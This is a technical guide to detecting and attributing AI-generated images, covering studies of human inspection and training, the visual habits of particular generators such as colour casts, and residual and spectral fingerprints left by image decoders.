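| What looks wrong | Possible cause in a real photograph | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Curved walls, stretched bodies near the edge | Fisheye or wide-angle lens | Correct the distortion and redraw the lines |
| Skin without pores | Make-up, retouching or a beauty filter | Compare with other photographs from the same account |
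| Shadows in several directions | Several lamps, uneven ground, perspective | Count the shadows of each object, then use drawn lines |
| Melted letters or merged fingers | Compression, movement, low resolution | Find a larger or earlier copy |
| Mismatched pockets or ornaments | Repairs, wear, handmade objects | Look for the same item in other pictures |
| Incorrect uniform, improbable scene | Improvised clothing, staged or unusual event | Ask someone who knows the place |

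An odd-looking face is a particularly poor reason to suspect that an image is generated. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that people often judge such faces to be AI-generated, although distinctive features were more common in the real faces studied.

### How well people judge images

Kamali and colleagues ran by far the largest of the main experiments, with 749,828 observations from 50,444 participants. Visitors to a public website judged images one at a time and learned the right answer after each. The main phase, between February and June 2024, used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, which the team had chosen for their realism from over 3,000. Participants correctly classified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones. These averages exclude 72 images that more than 90% of viewers classified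 correctly, so they describe the harder cases.

The researchers conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge because they offer more places for errors, but their averages only partly support this. Accuracy on generated images was 72.7% for portraits, 77.2% for single full-length figures and 76.2% for posed groups, but 73.4% for candid groups, the most complex type. The difference is clearer in the most deceptive tenth of the images, which included 16% of the portraits and 3% of the posed groups.

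The evidence for an effect of viewing time is stronger, because the experiment assigned it at random. Accuracy on generated images was 72% after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at about five seconds. Longer viewing helped most on images with functional errors, where accuracy rose 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 for anatomical and stylistic flaws.

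Participants' comments did not focus on the most common type of error. The team found functional errors in 58.7% of 218 of the more difficult images and anatomical errors in 51.4%, yet 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned how objects worked. These percentages cannot show how reliable each sign is, because the annotators were looking for flaws and the paper gives no comparable count for real photographs. They do suggest that many people stop after checking the hands and face.

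Inspection can become much less effective when the person making the images selects them carefully. Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the images they had selected and generated 482 more from the same prompts, without selecting among them. The selected images were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. They see human selection as a bottleneck for mass-produced fakes, but it hardly slows down someone who needs only one convincing picture.

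Two other studies found lower accuracy. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft quiz, who were right 62% of the time. They did best on human portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Kamali and colleagues found portraits difficult, but they compared them only with other scenes containing people. Portraits may well be harder to judge than posed groups and still easier than landscapes. The quiz result is more worrying for an office that checks pictures of floods and ruined buildings.

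*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people in 233 sessions of 20 images each. The 120 images were photographs of men and women from a web collection and Midjourney 7 pictures made from the captions of such photographs. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Average accuracy was 54%, and people who repeated the test barely improved. Participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average. Slower answers were more often right, but they chose their own pace, so the more careful participants may have been better at the task anyway.

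The title is too broad for the data, because results from 120 hand-picked images of one kind, from one generator, cannot establish what people can identify in general. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Selection alone does not explain the difference from the 76% accuracy in 2024, because those images were also hand-picked. The newer generator, simpler scenes and different participants are all plausible causes.

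### What training changes

Most training has taught people to look for specific faults. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis, Bunce and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier programmes had mixed results, and tests a brief course on rendering mistakes such as misaligned teeth and mismatched ears. Trained participants did better than untrained ones, but according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, typical participants still detected fake faces with only 51% accuracy. Super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, reached 64%.

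Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), a team led by the Australian National University, took a different approach in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, published in PNAS in June. They directed attention to general impressions instead of faults. The training had six blocks of 96 tasks, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. The 45 participants rated faces on six qualities. They knew which faces were real, but had to work out for themselves how the qualities differed: the generated faces were more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

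The researchers tested all 45 participants before and after the training, using faces that were not in it. When they had to pick the one generated face out of three, where guessing is right a third of the time, their average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved, and several came close to 100%. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results with its own participants.

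Every generated face came from StyleGAN3, a GAN that takes no text prompt. There is no evidence yet that the gain extends to faces from other generators, or to images of anything else. In AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works for other AI-generated faces. How long the benefit lasts is also unknown.

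One result suggests the lesson could even mislead. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used faces from diffusion models, participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the generated ones, the opposite of the StyleGAN pattern. The study also included a wider range of ethnic groups than the earlier work on StyleGAN faces, so the generator may not be the only reason for the difference. Until someone tests the six qualities on current text-to-image models, inspectors should not treat a bland, symmetrical face as evidence that an image is generated.

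### Whether to train inspectors

The argument against training people to spot visible errors is that those errors keep disappearing. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove a familiar clue, and Dawel adds that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies that recorded where people look, finds that detection gets harder as visible anomalies become rarer. It also found no single viewing strategy that reliably separates real faces from synthetic ones. Outdated knowledge can even mislead an inspector, who may accept a generated image as real because the hands are correct.

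Besides a list of faults, people can learn to take more time, examine objects as closely as faces, draw perspective lines and consider how a lens or filter might have caused what they see. These habits should stay useful for longer than a rule about fingers, although nobody has yet tested a course built on them. Visible errors also remain useful after compression has removed an image's fine statistical traces, provided they are still legible.

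Training is therefore most useful for analysts and fact-checkers who can spend several minutes on one image, and much less useful for moderators who have a few seconds for each upload. The exercises should mix real photographs with recent generated images of the same subjects, and give the answer after each one. Inspectors should then take a test on unfamiliar images, with separate scores for the fakes they catch and the real photographs they wrongly label as fake. When the office adds a new generator to its collection, it can repeat the test with images from that generator. In casework, an image should still go through the other checks even if a trained inspector finds nothing wrong with it.

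## Describing the visual habits of a particular model

A picture without visible errors can still show its generator's habits. The prompt "a photo of a black swan" leaves the light, the distance and the background open, and a generator tends to fill in such details similarly from one picture to the next. A dark pond in one picture may be chance, so the analyst looks for habits across the whole collection.

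### What to record

| Aspect | What to look for | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Palette | Colour cast, muted or narrow range of colours | Mean red, green and blue; spread of hue and saturation |
| Lighting | Haze, strong sun, deep shadow | Brightness percentiles; share of nearly black and nearly white pixels |
| Depth | Close or distant subjects, wide or narrow view | Distances and focal length from a depth-estimation program |
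| Composition | Size and position of the main subject | Share of the frame inside the subject's outline |
| People | The same type of face, age or clothing when the prompt specifies none | Counts over many images; skin tone after colour correction |
| Subjects | Objects that the prompt did not mention | Counts of such objects in automatic captions |

These values mean little until the analyst compares them with other generators' values for the same prompt. Suppose four generators draw the swan with an average brightness of 110, 120, 90 and 80. The mean is 100, so their offsets are +10, +20, −10 and −20. If a generator's offset keeps the same sign over hundreds of prompts, it is a habit of that generator. Peng and colleagues used this method to compare textures.

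*CoDA* (2026) pairs real photographs with generated versions of the same scenes and finds that the generated images often have more concentrated or muted palettes. But a tendency that many generators share can't identify a particular model.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin tone in images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Warm light changes the measured colour of skin, so the method first corrects the white balance, using the background as a reference. Without this step, an analyst could mistake a yellow cast for a tendency to generate certain skin tones.

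### Habits at three levels

Peng and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of visual habits. They chose the four open models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in June 2026: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each model generated four images of each of 1,000 objects. A standard image classifier, trained on 800 of the objects, correctly identified which model had made each of the 3,200 images of the other 200. It also identified the source of 98.94% of images generated from prompts that described scenes, such as "a bird eats a snake".

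To find out which properties make this possible, they reduced the images to simpler descriptions and trained a separate classifier on each. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Level | What the classifier received | Accuracy on new objects (%) | Accuracy on scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 measurements of texture | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Low | 60 measurements of colour | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| Low | 32 measurements of brightness and contrast | 91.3 | 85.2 |
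| Middle | Map of surface colours | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| Middle | Map of distances | 87.7 | 70.5 |
| Middle | Outline of the main objects | 59.5 | 46.7 |
| Descriptive | Caption describing the background | 70.9–71.8 | 60.5–65.1 |
| Descriptive | Caption describing the style | 65.6–68.8 | 54.8–60.2 |

The low-level cues are 225 numbers computed directly from the pixels. Measurements of fine texture were the most informative, but an analyst can't easily see or describe fine texture. Colour is easier to describe, and colour measurements alone identified the source more than 90% of the time.

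For the middle level, other programs estimated the objects' outlines, their distance from the camera, and the colour of each surface without light and shadow. Qwen-Image drew the largest objects on average. HunyuanImage had the widest field of view, so its objects could be closer to the camera and still take up less of the frame. The map of surface colours is a fairly detailed picture, which may be why it worked almost as well as the original image.

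The models also differed in how much colour varied over short distances compared with long ones. The researchers divided the typical colour difference between points very close together on an object by the typical difference between points far apart. The median ratio was 0.253 for Qwen-Image, 0.211 for HunyuanImage, 0.190 for HiDream and 0.188 for FLUX.2. Surfaces in Qwen-Image's pictures therefore have more small-scale colour variation, relative to large-scale variation, than those in the other models' pictures.

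At the descriptive level, three captioning models described the style and background of every image without seeing its prompt. A simple classifier gave more weight to words that were frequent in one caption and rare in others, and learned which words pointed to which generator. These words were among the five strongest for a generator with all three captioning models:

| Generator | Background | Style |
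|---|---|---|
| HiDream | window, brick | no word common to all three |
| FLUX.2 | warm | smooth |
| HunyuanImage | sunlit | dreamy |
| Qwen-Image | dark, green | dark, green |

The words are relative to the four generators compared. "Dark" means that captions of Qwen-Image's pictures used the word more than captions of the other three generators' pictures did, so adding a fifth generator that makes darker pictures could change the list.

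Advice on where to look helps people too. In a repeat of the human test, 61 new participants were advised to compare style, texture and background, and average accuracy rose from 62.61% to 71.64%. The advice didn't help with HunyuanImage or Qwen-Image.

The habits do not seem to depend much on the default settings, at least for FLUX.2. The original classifier still recognised at least 99.75% of FLUX.2 images made with between 25 and 75 denoising steps and weaker or stronger guidance. In a smaller test, with only 40 images from each of four closed services, including GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Nano Banana 2.1, texture measurements identified the right service for 98.33% of images.

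Peng and colleagues state several limits. The main results cover four open models, two sets of English prompts and one default configuration per model. These results apply only when an image's true source is one of the known generators, and they may not hold for future versions. The study did not establish what causes the habits. The programs that estimated depth and wrote captions may also have introduced errors.

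When the researchers gave their classifier 10,000 real photographs, it assigned FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%. The classifier had no option for "none of these". An image that resembles a generator's output is therefore not evidence that the image was generated.

### Counting words and objects

Captions also reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had four captioning models describe the same 10,000 pictures. A text classifier identified which model had written a caption 99.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, often mentioned lighting, and Gemini 1.5 Pro often mentioned the camera angle. An analyst who used one captioning model for FLUX.2 and another for Qwen-Image would partly be recording differences between the captioning models. The same captioning model should describe every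 image in a comparison, and a second one can check the result.

Tao and colleagues also used captions from three of these models as prompts for the generator FLUX.1-schnell. A classifier identified the captioner from the resulting images only 49.85% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. Much of the difference in detail, colour and layout had disappeared. How a scene is described seems to affect the image less than the choice of generator does, though these experiments used older generators than those Peng and colleagues tested.

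*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that some recurring details come from services that rewrite prompts. A type of person who recurs across images may therefore come from the service's rewriting rather than from the model.

To find recurring subjects, the analyst can adapt the method of Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They generated 300 images with each of 103 models, three for each of 100 objects, and used automatic captions to list what the images contained. They calculated three measures:

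- **Added or missing objects.** For each image, they computed 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, where X is the set of objects in the prompt and Y the set in the caption. If the prompt asks for an apple and a table and the caption also mentions a window, the value is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.
- **Missed prompts.** This is the share of images in which a classifier did not recognise the requested object.
- **Recurring extras.** They counted each unrequested object, sorted the counts from high to low, rescaled them to run from 1 to 0, and took the area under the resulting curve.

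A small area means that a few extra objects dominate. Counts of 40, 2, 1 and 1 give an area of 0.53, while 15, 14, 14 and 1 give 2.36. But the area also depends on how many different objects appear, and it doesn't show which they are, so a list of the objects and their counts is more useful for a catalogue.

Models tuned for art or a particular style had the strongest biases, while general-purpose models became less biased between August 2022 and December 2024. Recurring subjects may therefore be a better clue to a specialised model than to a recent general one. These counts omit common colour words, so they don't measure a model's palette.

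### The yellow cast of ChatGPT images

After OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, users noticed that its pictures looked yellow. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) described the same tendency towards yellow, orange and warm light when the prompt did not specify colours. They also saw light and colour change when they asked for an exact copy of an image. They made these observations by eye and did not measure the colour cast.

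Asking a model to copy an image makes it possible to measure the colour cast, because the original shows what the colours should have been. For *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*, Freepik asked GPT-4o to replicate a set of reference images and compared the mean red, green and blue values of each pair. All three were slightly lower in the copies, but blue fell by far the most, which makes a picture look yellow. Freepik does not say how many images it used, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells image tools, including one that corrects colour.

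The table illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and Δ is the copy's mean minus the original's. The warm shift is w = (ΔR + ΔG)/2 − ΔB, so a positive value means a shift towards yellow.

| Reference image | Original R, G, B | Copy R, G, B | ΔR, ΔG, ΔB | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey card | 128, 128, 128 | 125, 124, 113 | −3, −4, −15 | 11.5 |
| Street | 140, 135, 130 | 136, 130, 114 | −4, −5, −16 | 11.5 |
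| Sea | 96, 104, 118 | 93, 101, 106 | −3, −3, −12 | 9.0 |
| White wall | 181, 178, 172 | 178, 173, 158 | −3, −5, −14 | 10.0 |
| Night scene | 72, 70, 69 | 70, 67, 62 | −2, −3, −7 | 4.5 |

The average shift is 9.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.7 to 12.9. Five pairs would be enough to show a cast of this size, although a catalogue should use more pairs and a wider range of subjects. The analyst should also send the same references through another generator. If both sets of copies shift equally, the analyst's own software may be the cause, for example by mishandling a colour profile.

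Freepik found that multiplying each colour channel by its own factor removed the cast better than adding a constant. For example, blue fell by an average of 12.8 over the five images. Adding this back to the night scene would raise its blue from 62 to about 75, well above the original 69, while multiplying by 1.12, the ratio of the original to the copied blue values, gives 69.

This test measures how the generator handles an input image, and it may behave differently when given only text. For text prompts, the analyst can ask for a greyscale picture, in which red, green and blue should be equal at every pixel. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's greyscale pictures had unequal channels. Unequal values alone don't prove a yellow cast, so the analyst needs to check whether blue is consistently the lowest.

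### Whether later OpenAI models still have it

OpenAI has since replaced this generator several times, and there seems to be no published copy test of the later ones. The available evidence is mostly impressions. In April 2026, shortly before the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0, Azael123 (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum whether the "yellow filter" had finally gone. In the post, *I showed my son the GPT Image 2 leaks*, Azael123 attributes the filter to DALL·E 3, an earlier generator, which shows how easily people can attach an impression to the wrong version.

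Later complaints are about noise rather than a yellow cast. *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, a user-maintained list on OpenAI's forum, includes visible noise among the faults of Images 2.0 but does not mention a yellow cast. OpenAI's announcement of the next version, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), promises more natural lighting and richer textures and does not mention a cast either. Two days later, TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’* again criticised noise.

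The cast has probably weakened or disappeared, since these users would likely have noticed a strong one. A catalogue should still list it as measured for GPT-4o and untested for Images 2.0 and 2.5 until someone repeats the copy test.

New images may still have the yellow cast even if new models no longer produce it. When OpenAI introduced a successor to the GPT-4o tool, users could still reach the old version through a custom GPT, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT image generation is now faster and better at following tweaks*. A yellow cast therefore cannot show that an image dates from 2025.

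### Entering an unconfirmed observation

On Google's developer forum, *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast* describes a similar problem in two of Google's image models in 2026. The developers give unusually precise conditions but no colour measurements, and the thread contains no confirmation from Google. The observation is worth recording, provided the entry makes its status clear:

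| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Slight pink tint across edited images |
| Generators | Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, since the change from the "Preview" to the "Image" version |
| Conditions | Edits at 2K and 4K resolution; barely visible or absent at 1K; stronger after repeated generation |
| Source | Developers' forum thread, with example images |
| Access | Google's Vertex AI and the hosting service Replicate |
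| Measurement | None |
| Status | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Next test | Copy 50 neutral images once at each resolution and compare mean colours |

Pink means too little green relative to red and blue, so the test measures (ΔR + ΔB)/2 − ΔG. If the report is right, the average should be clearly above zero at 2K and 4K and close to zero at 1K. The entry's status then changes to "confirmed" or "not reproduced", with the date and the number of images. An observation that fails the test should stay in the catalogue, because someone will probably report it again.

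Regenerating an image repeatedly can also exaggerate a model's habits. One of the developers' examples had been regenerated three times, which they acknowledge exaggerates the tint. In *ACEdit* (2026), FLUX.2 Klein also accumulated colour shifts and lost detail when repeatedly asked to keep an image unchanged. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes how parts of an image that were not meant to change drift towards the generator's usual texture and style. Repetition can make a faint habit easier to find, but the analyst should measure its strength after a single pass.

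### What habits can and cannot support

Visual habits are most useful for sorting, for example when many suspicious accounts post pictures with the same hazy sunlight, wide view and brick walls. An analyst can also use them to decide which generators to test first with more reliable methods. A habit can be explained to a colleague in a sentence, which is hard to do with a texture measurement.

Visual habits are weak proof of which model made an image, because generators share them. When Peng and colleagues left HiDream out of the training set, the classifier assigned 93% of HiDream's images to FLUX.2. Suppose 60% of one generator's pictures have warm backgrounds, compared with 20% of those from all other candidates. If the analyst gave that generator a 10% chance of being the source before seeing the background, a warm one raises the chance only to 25%. Several such pictures from the same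 account add less evidence than they seem to, because one prompt or filter may explain all the warm backgrounds.

A user can also override most habits through the prompt, for example by asking for cold light or a plain background. Providers are trying to weaken these habits too. Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead on images, says in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026): "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world."

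Simple editing can often remove a colour habit. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* gives readers a short script that ChatGPT can run to correct the cast. Adding the tint to a genuine photograph is just as easy, and someone could do so to discredit it. In the worked example, multiplying a genuine photograph's blue values by about 0.9 would give it much the same tint. Evening light or a popular filter might also have this effect.

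## Measuring traces that the eye cannot see

A user can hide a generator's warm colour cast by asking for cold light, but no prompt changes how the decoder enlarges a latent into pixels. This enlargement leaves faint marks, which an analyst can bring out by averaging many filtered images, measuring how strongly an image varies at each spatial frequency, or passing the image through a known autoencoder to see how much it changes. Ordinary resizing and JPEG compression can spoil each of these measurements or produce a convincing false result.

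### Averaging residuals

Subtracting a smoothed copy of an image x from the original leaves its residual:

r = x − denoise(x)

Marra and colleagues treat each residual from one generator as a sum, rᵢ = F + wᵢ. F is the fingerprint, which is the same in every image, and wᵢ is leftover detail from image i, such as the edges of leaves or strands of hair. The average of N residuals is

F̂ = F + (1/N) Σ wᵢ.

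At any given pixel, the leftover detail in one image has nothing to do with the detail in the next. If its standard deviation is σ, the sum of N such values has a standard deviation of σ√N, and dividing by N leaves σ/√N. The fingerprint does not shrink. Suppose the leftover detail varies by 10 grey levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the fingerprint has a strength of 0.5:

| Images averaged | Remaining noise | Fingerprint divided by noise |
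|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 |

With 1,000 images the pattern is recognisable but rough, and with 10,000 it is clean. A fingerprint half as strong needs four times as many images to be equally clear. Two GANs in the 2018 experiments differed by about this much. The energy of the averaged residual settled at 0.0377 for one that turned oranges into apples and at 0.0088 for one that generated images of kitchens, so the first pattern was about twice as strong.

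A pattern of 0.5 grey levels can be detected in a single image with noise of 10 because the comparison uses every pixel at once. The program shifts the residual and the fingerprint so that each averages zero, scales both to length 1, multiplies them pixel by pixel and adds up the products to get their correlation. In the example, an image from the right generator would have a correlation of about 0.05 with a perfectly known fingerprint. An unrelated image of 256 by 256 pixels would typically score within 1/√65,536, or 0.004, of zero. The real margin is smaller because the noise in neighbouring pixels is not independent, but it can still be large enough to use. When Marra and colleagues used this correlation to tell new images of one GAN from those of the other, the AUC was 0.990 for the first fingerprint and 0.998 for the second.

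A year later, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2019), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, found that even minor differences in training give a GAN a different fingerprint. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* extended the method to diffusion models, using 1,000 residuals per generator. GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion had strong periodic patterns like those of GANs, while ADM and DALL·E 2 had weak patterns.

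Averaging only works if the fingerprint falls on the same pixels every time. Resizing stretches or squeezes it and cropping shifts it, so the residual no longer lines up with the stored pattern. Compression can also weaken the fingerprint. When Marra and colleagues compressed all their GAN images at JPEG quality 95, which is very light compression, the share they attributed correctly fell only from 90.3% to 90.1%. They left resizing and blurring for later work.

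A false fingerprint can come from anything that stays in the same place across the collection, such as a logo in the corner, a border or the grid left by JPEG compression. The grid can appear in images that nobody has compressed. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) reports a regular pattern in the output of two diffusion models trained on photographs of bedrooms. The pattern matched the one in real photographs saved at JPEG quality 75. Every photograph in the training set had been saved at that quality, and the models had learned to reproduce the compression marks. Versions of the same two models trained on ImageNet, where the JPEG marks are barely visible, did not produce them.

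The analyst should therefore average the residuals of real photographs too, using the same denoising filter, image size and compression. A pattern that appears in both averages can't distinguish the generator from a camera.

### How enlargement leaves copies in the spectrum

The averaged pattern is easier to interpret as a sum of waves. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels has a frequency of 1/8, and the fastest possible alternation, from light to dark and back every two pixels, has a frequency of 1/2. For an image of W by H pixels, the Fourier transform

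X(k, l) = Σ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(km/W + ln/H))

gives the strength and position of the wave that completes k cycles across the width and l cycles down the height. These whole numbers are called bins. The power spectrum S(k, l) is the average of |X(k, l)|² over many images or residuals. It ignores where in the picture each wave starts, so a simple shift does not affect it.

Peaks appear in this spectrum because of the way networks enlarge images. One common method, transposed convolution, amounts to inserting zeros between the existing values and then running a learned filter over the result. The effect is easiest to follow in a single row of pixels, x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on, whose transform at frequency f is

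X(f) = Σ x[n] e^(−2πifn).

Adding 1 to f multiplies each term by e^(−2πin), which equals 1 for every whole number n. X therefore repeats itself at intervals of 1. To enlarge the row s times, the network puts s − 1 zeros after each pixel, which moves pixel n to position sn. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the transform of the longer row is

Y(f) = Σ x[n] e^(−2πif·sn) = X(sf).

Y repeats at intervals of 1/s. The enlarged row contains the original content and copies of it at higher frequencies, and the filter has to remove the copies.

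Take a row that the network doubles in length, with a wave of 0.2 cycles per pixel. In the longer row this wave has a frequency of 0.1, and a copy appears at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Suppose the filter replaces each value with the average of itself and its neighbour. Its response is

|H(f)| = |1 + e^(−2πif)| / 2 = |cos πf|.

The filter passes 95% of the wave's amplitude at 0.1 but also about 31% of the copy's at 0.4, so the copy remains at roughly a third of the wave's strength. A perfect filter would pass everything below 0.25 and nothing above it, but it would have to be infinitely wide, and the filters in a generator cover only a few pixels.

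The sharpest peaks come from the average brightness, which is by far the strongest component of most images. Its frequency is zero, so doubling the image's size puts its copy at 0.5. The averaging filter removes this copy because cos(π/2) is zero. A learned filter's two weights are rarely equal. If they were 0.52 and 0.48, and the network doubled the result to make up for the zeros, a flat grey area with a value of 100 would come out as 104, 96, 104, 96. Later layers can correct some of this, but whatever remains falls on the same pixels in every image.

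A decoder that enlarges the latent eightfold usually does so in three doublings. Alternations from the first, second and third doublings have periods of eight, four and two pixels in the final image, so all the resulting frequencies are multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, the peaks can therefore fall at bins 128, 256, 384 and 512, where 512 is the highest frequency the image can hold. The same spacing applies vertically, so the full spectrum can show a grid of bright points.

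Corvi and colleagues confirmed this with three versions of Latent Diffusion. Two enlarge the latent fourfold and produced peaks at multiples of 1/4, although one was trained on ImageNet and the other on celebrity portraits. The third enlarges it eightfold and produced peaks at multiples of 1/8. By the same reasoning, a sixteenfold decoder such as HunyuanImage 3.0's could leave peaks at every 64th bin of a 1,024-pixel image.

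### Reading the spectra of real generators

Generators with related designs can have nearly the same spectrum. Tariang and colleagues found very similar peaks for Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney 5, but large differences between DALL·E Mini, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. They describe the last three as releases of DALL·E, although independent developers, not OpenAI, made DALL·E Mini. OpenAI's own DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 still differ greatly, so a product's name is a poor guide to its fingerprint.

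A detector trained on Latent Diffusion images was almost perfect on Midjourney 5 images from the social network X. Tariang and colleagues attribute this to the artefacts the two models share. The detector did equally well on DALL·E 3, whose spectrum was not similar, so it probably also used something other than the spectral peaks.

Some generators leave no obvious peaks in the power spectrum, so Corvi and colleagues also computed the autocorrelation, which measures how closely pixels a fixed distance apart resemble each other. In theory the two contain the same information, because each is the Fourier transform of the other, but a faint repeating pattern is sometimes easier to see in one of them.

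Another approach compares overall power levels instead of peaks. Averaging the spectrum over all directions gives a single curve of power against frequency. In photographs this curve falls roughly as 1/f^α, with α close to 2. Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's images with the photographs it was trained on, so that differences in subject would not distort the comparison. The generated images deviated from the expected curve in at least one range, and usually had too little power at middle frequencies. The exceptions were some generators trained on FFHQ, a set of portraits. The real portraits in FFHQ had already been resized, which smooths an image, and they deviated from the expected curve in much the same way. A resized photograph can therefore look generated by this measure.

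*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) examines the far end of the curve. In photographs, power keeps falling up to the highest frequency, whereas in generated images it falls and then turns upwards again. The size of this upturn is

Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ),

where ρ is the frequency on a scale that ends at 1, and the minimum is over the highest part of that scale. If power doubles between its lowest point and the end, Δ is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. The upturn occurs in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. It also occurs in real photographs that have merely passed through an autoencoder.

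Editing tools can therefore cause false alarms. Suppose someone uses a diffusion-based tool to remove a lamp post from a genuine photograph. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) explains that such tools can send the whole picture through the autoencoder, not only the edited part. In tests with three editing models, this removed much of the high-frequency detail from unedited areas and made their spectra resemble those of generated areas. A suspicious spectrum may therefore come from editing a real photograph rather than generating the whole scene.

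Resizing an image changes a peak's frequency but not its bin, because the bin number is the count of cycles across the whole picture. If someone reduces a 1,024-pixel image to 768 pixels, the peak at bin 128 stays there, although its frequency rises from 1/8 to 1/6 cycles per pixel. The highest available bin is now 384, so the peak at 512 is lost. At 200 pixels the limit is bin 100, and none of the four peaks can remain in place. Cropping leaves the frequency at 1/8 but moves the peak to a different bin, which is 96 in a crop 768 pixels wide. An analyst who finds evenly spaced peaks in an unexpected place can use these rules to work out what may have happened to the file.

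JPEG compression is a greater problem because it processes images in blocks of eight by eight pixels. The edges of those blocks create peaks at multiples of 1/8, the same frequencies at which an eightfold decoder leaves peaks. A peak at bin 128 of a 1,024-pixel JPEG is therefore weak evidence of a generator unless it is clearly stronger than in photographs of the same size and quality. Corvi and colleagues blurred, sharpened, resized and compressed Stable Diffusion images, and in most cases the pattern no longer resembled the original. After strong compression, only the JPEG pattern was visible. Enlarging a photograph in editing software can also produce false peaks, because it creates copies of the spectrum that the software's filter may not fully remove.

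Developers can weaken the traces as well. According to the technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026), Durall and colleagues linked the distorted spectra to the enlarging layers in 2020 and also proposed a remedy. They added a term to the training objective that penalises a generator when its spectrum differs from that of real images. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that later researchers removed the artefacts with a small change to a GAN's enlarging layer, and that a second team found the same across eight designs.

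*S^2F-Net* (2026) goes further and describes the structured traces as effectively suppressed in the next generation of models. The upturn at the highest frequencies suggests that this is too broad, since a generator can lose its sharp peaks and still get the overall curve wrong. But an analyst should not expect a new generator to produce the bright grid of points that made older ones easy to recognise.

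### Attribution from 384 numbers

*PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a compact description of the spectrum could distinguish generators. The researchers divided the spectrum of each colour channel into 64 rings, from low to high frequency. For each ring they recorded the average strength of the waves and a summary of their phase, which describes where the waves start. Three channels with 64 rings and two values per ring give 384 numbers for an image of any size. The researchers then used linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to find weighted sums of these numbers that group images from the same generator and separate those from different ones.

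The team made 36,000 images with six generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, DALL·E 2 and SANA. Each generator received the same 40 prompts, and no prompt appeared in both the training and the test set. Across 1,000 random splits, the method named the right generator for 92.04% of the test images on average, compared with 17% for guessing. Phase was of little use alone, but combining it with strength raised accuracy by 3.23 percentage points. Cropping may remove this gain, because shifting an image changes the phase of its waves but not their strength.

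Confusion between DALL·E 2 and SANA accounted for 172 of the 575 mistakes in a typical split, while the method recognised images from FuseDream, an older GAN-based system, almost perfectly. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 88% on collections by other researchers. Ricco and colleagues blame JPEG and WebP compression for the lowest result, which was on the DeepGuardDB collection. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in their generators and image sizes, and the team did not compress its own images to isolate the effect.

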